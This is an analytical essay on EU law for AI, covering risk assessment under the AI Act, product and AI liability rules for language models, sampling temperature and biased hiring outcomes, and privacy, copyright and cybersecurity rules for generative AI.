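In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, argues that an assessor must consider each right separately rather than add up the effects on different rights. Good data protection, for instance, does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. He would rate the likelihood and severity of the impact on each right on a scale from low to very high. He accepts that courts and legislatures must sometimes prefer one right to another, but he wants that balancing to come after the assessment, so that it cannot hide how severely a right is affected.

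Novelli and colleagues seem to follow this order, since they weigh the values only after the matrix has produced a category. But they also balance values earlier, when they assess exposure, by weighing the principles that the software threatens against those it promotes, such as safety and efficiency. Exposure affects severity, which affects the category, so the software's benefits can count twice, first by lowering its risk category and then in the weight formula.

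Mantelero (2025), in the chapter *The AI Act*, criticises an American risk framework that lets developers weigh the benefits of AI against its harms, because companies have no democratic mandate to decide which benefits justify limiting people's rights. Public bodies may have such a mandate, so the objection has little force against the authors' plan for national authorities, but it applies directly to their suggestion that companies use the method themselves. Casolari's constitutional chapter raises a similar worry.

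Gasiola and colleagues give some support to the other side, arguing that the Act already weighs a system's purpose against its harm when it classifies risk. For example, it bans emotion recognition in the workplace but makes an exception for medical and safety purposes. This is good evidence that benefits can affect the category. But the legislature weighed them and wrote the exception into the law, which is different from letting a company do that weighing for its own product.

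### A later version without numbers

Two of the authors, Rotolo and Novelli, have since worked on a qualitative approach. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) return to the reoffending software. They keep the determinants, likelihood and severity, but leave out the weight formula and describe the final balancing as a qualitative judgement.

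Their approach combines two ideas from legal theory. In definitional balancing, whoever decides a conflict between rights also sets a rule for similar future cases. In defeasible reasoning, a conclusion holds until new information defeats it. For example, an authority might allow a system on the condition that its operators check it for bias, and withdraw permission if the data later show discrimination.

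They illustrate this with a university that uses AI to award scholarships. If the university asks students for consent and stores little data, it promotes privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. If it doesn't ask for consent, selecting by income promotes social assistance and selecting by academic record promotes merit, but either choice weakens privacy.

Unlike a single quotient, this method shows which right each option sacrifices. Definitional balancing could also reduce differences between countries, provided authorities follow each other's rules. But the university still has to decide whether privacy matters more than merit, and Ferrigno and colleagues think such priorities are hard to defend outside a specific scenario. They leave a formal model and algorithms to future work.

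### The three proposed uses under the adopted Act

Novelli and colleagues suggest using their method to assign systems to risk categories, decide whether a risk is significant, and manage risk inside companies. They based these suggestions on drafts of the Act, and the adopted text changes all three.

Casolari and his co-authors consider assigning risk categories the least feasible use of their method. The adopted Act leaves little room for it because the bans and the list of high-risk uses are written into the legislation. A national authority can correct a provider that wrongly claims an exemption, but it cannot otherwise move a system from one category to another. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed, and scenarios could help with that comparison. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission had presented no specific method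 for calculating risk in its original impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines.

The law on software that predicts reoffending has also changed since the example was written. Article 5(1)(d) now bans predictions that someone will commit a crime, but only when they rest solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Annex III classifies tools as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to assess reoffending without relying solely on profiling. It also lists tools that help judges apply the law to the facts. The Act therefore uses both categories that passed the test with C at 4, and distinguishes between them by what the prediction is based on.

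Casolari and his co-authors expected deployers to show that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, the provider makes and documents this assessment instead. A system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already completed, or detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement. The exemption never applies to a system in a listed field that profiles people. It therefore could not cover the co-authors' own example, software that predicts a defendant's behaviour from personal data, because this is profiling. They also proposed extending the review to banned systems, but the Act does not do this.

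Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a risk management system, as Mantelero explains. The paper wrongly assigns this duty to deployers. The difference matters for the method because a provider knows the software but may know little about the courts that will use it. Article 9 also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Mantelero criticises this limit because the same system can be more dangerous in one setting than in another.

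The deployer's knowledge is more useful under Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The authors mention this assessment only briefly, as another possible use of their proportionality test. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and for detecting financial fraud. Parliament's draft would also have required a detailed mitigation plan and a six-week consultation. The final article contains neither, although Ferrigno and colleagues still list both.

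A court service that wanted to use the reoffending software would probably have to carry out this assessment. It would need to describe how and how often it would use the software, who might be harmed, what the specific risks were, how people would supervise the system and what would happen if something went wrong. Most of the paper's drivers would fit under these headings, including the judges' understanding of statistics, which the provider could hardly know. After the assessment, the court service might train its judges or decide not to use the software. A favourable assessment would not move the software out of the high-risk category.

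## Liability and other EU law for generative AI

The AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before an AI system harms anyone, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to deal with this. Businesses also wanted clearer rules. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) cites a survey in which 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, and no other external obstacle ranked higher. In the liability section of the generative AI article, Casolari, Novelli and Hacker ask how well the two directives would work for language models.

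### Two routes to compensation

The revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. The proposed AI Liability Directive covered fault-based claims, in which the victim would sue someone who had broken a duty deliberately or through negligence. National law would decide what counted as fault.

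People harmed by AI may struggle to prove either kind of claim because the company holds the technical information and the system may be opaque. Both directives therefore allowed a claimant with a plausible case to ask the court to order disclosure of the defendant's evidence. They also allowed the court to apply a rebuttable presumption, treating a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

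The table compares the final product liability rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), with the proposed fault-based liability rules. Its account of the proposed rules follows the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) and the Council of the EU's *Detailed explanation of the specific provisions in the proposal*.

| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (proposal) |
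| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Who is liable | The manufacturer and, in some cases, importers and other suppliers | Anyone at fault, including private users |
| Damage | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless used only for work), and loss of data (unless used for work at all) | Whatever national law compensates, including discrimination |
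| Disclosure | All products, including software | High-risk AI systems |
| If the defendant withholds evidence | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a breach of duty |
| Presumption of causation | The defect caused the damage, if the damage is typical of it, or if proof is excessively difficult and the link is likely | The fault influenced the AI system's output, if this is likely in the circumstances |

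Only the product rules became law. Parliament and Council adopted them on 23 October 2024, and they apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A language model released before 9 December 2026 could come under the new rules later, because the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat a substantial modification, including one made by an update or continuous learning, as a new release.

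The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The generative AI article predates these decisions and treats both texts as proposals.

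### Which models the rules should cover

Novelli and colleagues object that the AI Liability Directive's disclosure duty and presumption of causation applied only to high-risk systems, which could leave out many language models. They are right about disclosure, but Article 1 extended the rules on the burden of proof to damage from any AI system (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*). A court could also presume causation for a system that was not high-risk if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove.

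The authors would extend both tools to all general-purpose models, including openly licensed ones. They reason that the AI Act already makes providers keep records, so providers should have the information needed after an incident. This reasoning is weaker for open models, because the Act exempts most of their providers from its documentation duties. And if another company runs the model, that company has the logs. But a study that Parliament's research service published in September 2024 also recommended including general-purpose models.

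The rules could be too strict for some models, so the paper suggests exemptions based on risk scenarios or fields of use. A model used in video games, for example, could be exempt.

Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor at the University of Strathclyde, argues that risk is the wrong basis for liability rules, because liability law applies after the harm has occurred. His objection is convincing here. If a character in a game encouraged a child to self-harm, the injury would be just as serious even though games are usually low-risk. The exemption would also make it harder for the family to get the evidence. The cost of keeping records for unlikely lawsuits would be a better argument for exemptions, but the authors do not estimate it.

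The AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn, so this recommendation can no longer be carried out by amending it. The Product Liability Directive achieves part of the recommendation, since its disclosure duty applies regardless of a system's risk category under the AI Act. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

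### Defects and random output

Both proposals let a court presume a defect or fault if a company had broken relevant requirements of the AI Act. Novelli and colleagues think providers of language models may struggle to meet these requirements, because the effects of a model without a specific purpose are hard to predict. They recommend additional criteria for judging defect and fault, based on how well a company controls and monitors random output.

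A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature (T) controls the draw. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them probability p when T is 1, the probability at another temperature is:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Lowering T makes the likelier answer even more likely. Top-k sampling, which the paper also lists, limits the draw to the k most probable words.

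Neither technique ensures that the more likely answer is correct. Suppose a model screens job applications by answering "invite" or "reject", and is slightly more likely to reject one qualified applicant than to invite them. It also slightly favors applicant A over applicant B, who is equally qualified but belongs to a different ethnic group.

| Outcome | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
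| Wrongly rejects the qualified applicant | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Invites applicant A | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| Invites applicant B | 45% | 40% | 12% |

The output becomes more predictable, but the error becomes almost certain and the gap between A and B grows from 10 to 76 percentage points. A company could therefore meet a criterion based on randomness while discriminating more than before.

The article also recommends dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This can help a model perform better on new cases, but it does not control how the model samples words when someone uses it.

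The paper's monitoring proposal is more useful. Companies would measure how uncertain an output is, so that users know when the model is close to guessing. But an output can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. A court judging screening software would learn more from its error rates and the share of applicants it accepts in each group. Less random output does have one advantage in a lawsuit, because an expert can rerun an application and expect the same result.

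The final directive does not adopt the paper's criteria. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider all the circumstances. These include foreseeable use and any ability to learn after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Randomness alone therefore does not excuse a provider. A provider can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Courts can still consider how a company controlled and monitored its model, so this recommendation could still guide them.

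### What companies should disclose

The Product Liability Directive requires disclosure for all AI systems, but the AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk ones. An ordinary general-purpose provider must document how it trained and tested its model, but it has no general duty to keep recording how the model performs. Novelli and colleagues also point out that neither proposal specified what a defendant had to disclose. They suggest:

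- a report of the incident, with its exact time and a short description
- timestamped logs of the exchanges between the user and the model, which an outside auditor might check
- documentation showing why the company chose its training data and whether the data are representative

This would help a claimant considerably. In a recruitment case, the logs, unlike general information about training data, could show the instructions the model received and its answers. But logs also contain personal data about people who will never sue, and the proposal does not limit how long companies keep the logs.

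The final directive has no such list. It requires defendants to disclose relevant evidence they have, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Its recitals leave it to national law how specific a request must be. Under the recitals, a defendant may also have to compile a new document from existing evidence, so a court could order something like the authors' incident report. If a product lacks a legally required means of keeping logs, the court presumes that it is defective.

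However, there may be no logging duty to breach for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a court cannot order a company to disclose logs it never kept. The list of evidence is now the most useful of the three recommendations in practice, because claimants can already ask for these records and judges can treat them as relevant without any change to EU law.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant after a language model has ranked the applications. The applicant suspects that the model ranked her lower because of her foreign surname.

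The applicant first has to find out that the employer used AI. *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* (Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues, 2023), an earlier article that Casolari co-wrote, calls this problem the "information gap". It gives the example of a woman who never sees the job offers that men see, and so has no rejection to question. It recommends incentives for providers to share information with independent auditors, so that groups at greater risk of bias or errors can be warned. This recommendation does not depend on the directive, which has since been withdrawn. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system, but only from December 2027.

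Under the Product Liability Directive, her claim would probably fail even with perfect evidence of bias. The screening software is a product and its developer counts as a manufacturer, but a lost job is not one of the listed types of damage. According to the recitals, pure economic loss and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness. She would then have to show that the software was unsafe, not just unfair, and that it caused her illness. A court might doubt that illness is a typical result of a biased ranking.

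The AI Liability Directive would have covered discrimination if national law treated it as compensable. She would have had to:

1. **Make the claim plausible.** The court could then order the provider or the employer to disclose evidence, because recruitment is a high-risk use. Ziosi and colleagues criticise the proposal for leaving "plausible" undefined, and a single rejection letter might not be enough.
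2. **Prove fault.** She might show that the provider had trained the model on data that fell short of the AI Act's standards. This would require technical and legal knowledge that most applicants lack. If the defendant withheld evidence, the court would presume a breach of duty.
3. **Connect the fault to the ranking.** The court could presume this link if it was likely.
4. **Prove that the ranking caused her loss.** The presumption did not extend to this step, which would be hard if many qualified people had applied.

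The German think tank cep notes that the directive did not apply where an AI system only provided information for a decision. An employer could therefore have defeated the claim altogether by arguing that the model just ranked the candidates and a human recruiter chose among them.

The applicant now has to rely on other law. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In the *Meister* case (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information may count against the employer.

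Data protection law may also help. In the *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a third party's decision depended heavily on it. Novelli and colleagues infer that a language model's ranking can also be an automated decision, even if a person signs off on it. EU law generally prohibits such decisions unless a specific law allows them, the person affected explicitly consents or they are necessary for a contract. A recruiter's signature would therefore protect the employer less under data protection law than it might have under the AI Liability Directive.

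### Privacy

Casolari's co-authors wrote the rest of the article. Novelli and colleagues begin their discussion of privacy with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for using personal data. Developers cannot realistically ask for consent from everyone whose data they collect from the web, so they must show that their legitimate interests outweigh those people's rights. This is difficult for models that can reveal their training data. The use of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is even harder to justify because the GDPR has no general balancing test for such data. The Court of Justice has also ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they only allow someone to infer such information. The co-authors therefore propose a new exemption for socially beneficial AI training, with strong safeguards.

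In November 2025 the Commission proposed a similar exemption, in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Developers would have to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. The Commission's version is broader in one respect, because it covers AI development generally and does not require a social benefit.

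### Copyright

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content, unless the rightholder has opted out. The co-authors think this exception could cover the training of language models, and they welcome the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs. But companies may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, so they want a broad reading that covers both training and testing a model. They warn that the exception may not apply if the model's output competes with the original works.

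"Generative AI in EU Law" concludes that a prompt alone probably does not involve enough human creativity for the output to be protected by copyright. As one solution, it considers giving businesses rights in AI output as if the model were an employee. The analogy is weak because an employer normally acquires rights in something a human author created.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorised in a model were copies and that the mining exception did not cover them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, whereas the co-authors had expected the user who wrote the prompt to be liable first. Higher courts may disagree, as this was a first-instance judgment.

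### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. It covers most AI systems on the EU market but has no specific rules for generative AI. The co-authors want to add general-purpose models to its list of important products, such as operating systems and password managers, which face stricter checks. They reason that a flaw in one model can spread to thousands of products, so fixing it at the source is cheaper. For models offered as cloud services, they look to the NIS2 Directive, which requires important service providers to manage security risks and report certain incidents within 24 hours.

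The adopted Cyber Resilience Act lists virtual assistants for smart homes as important products but does not name general-purpose models. Its first major duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and require manufacturers to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The main security requirements take effect in December 2027.
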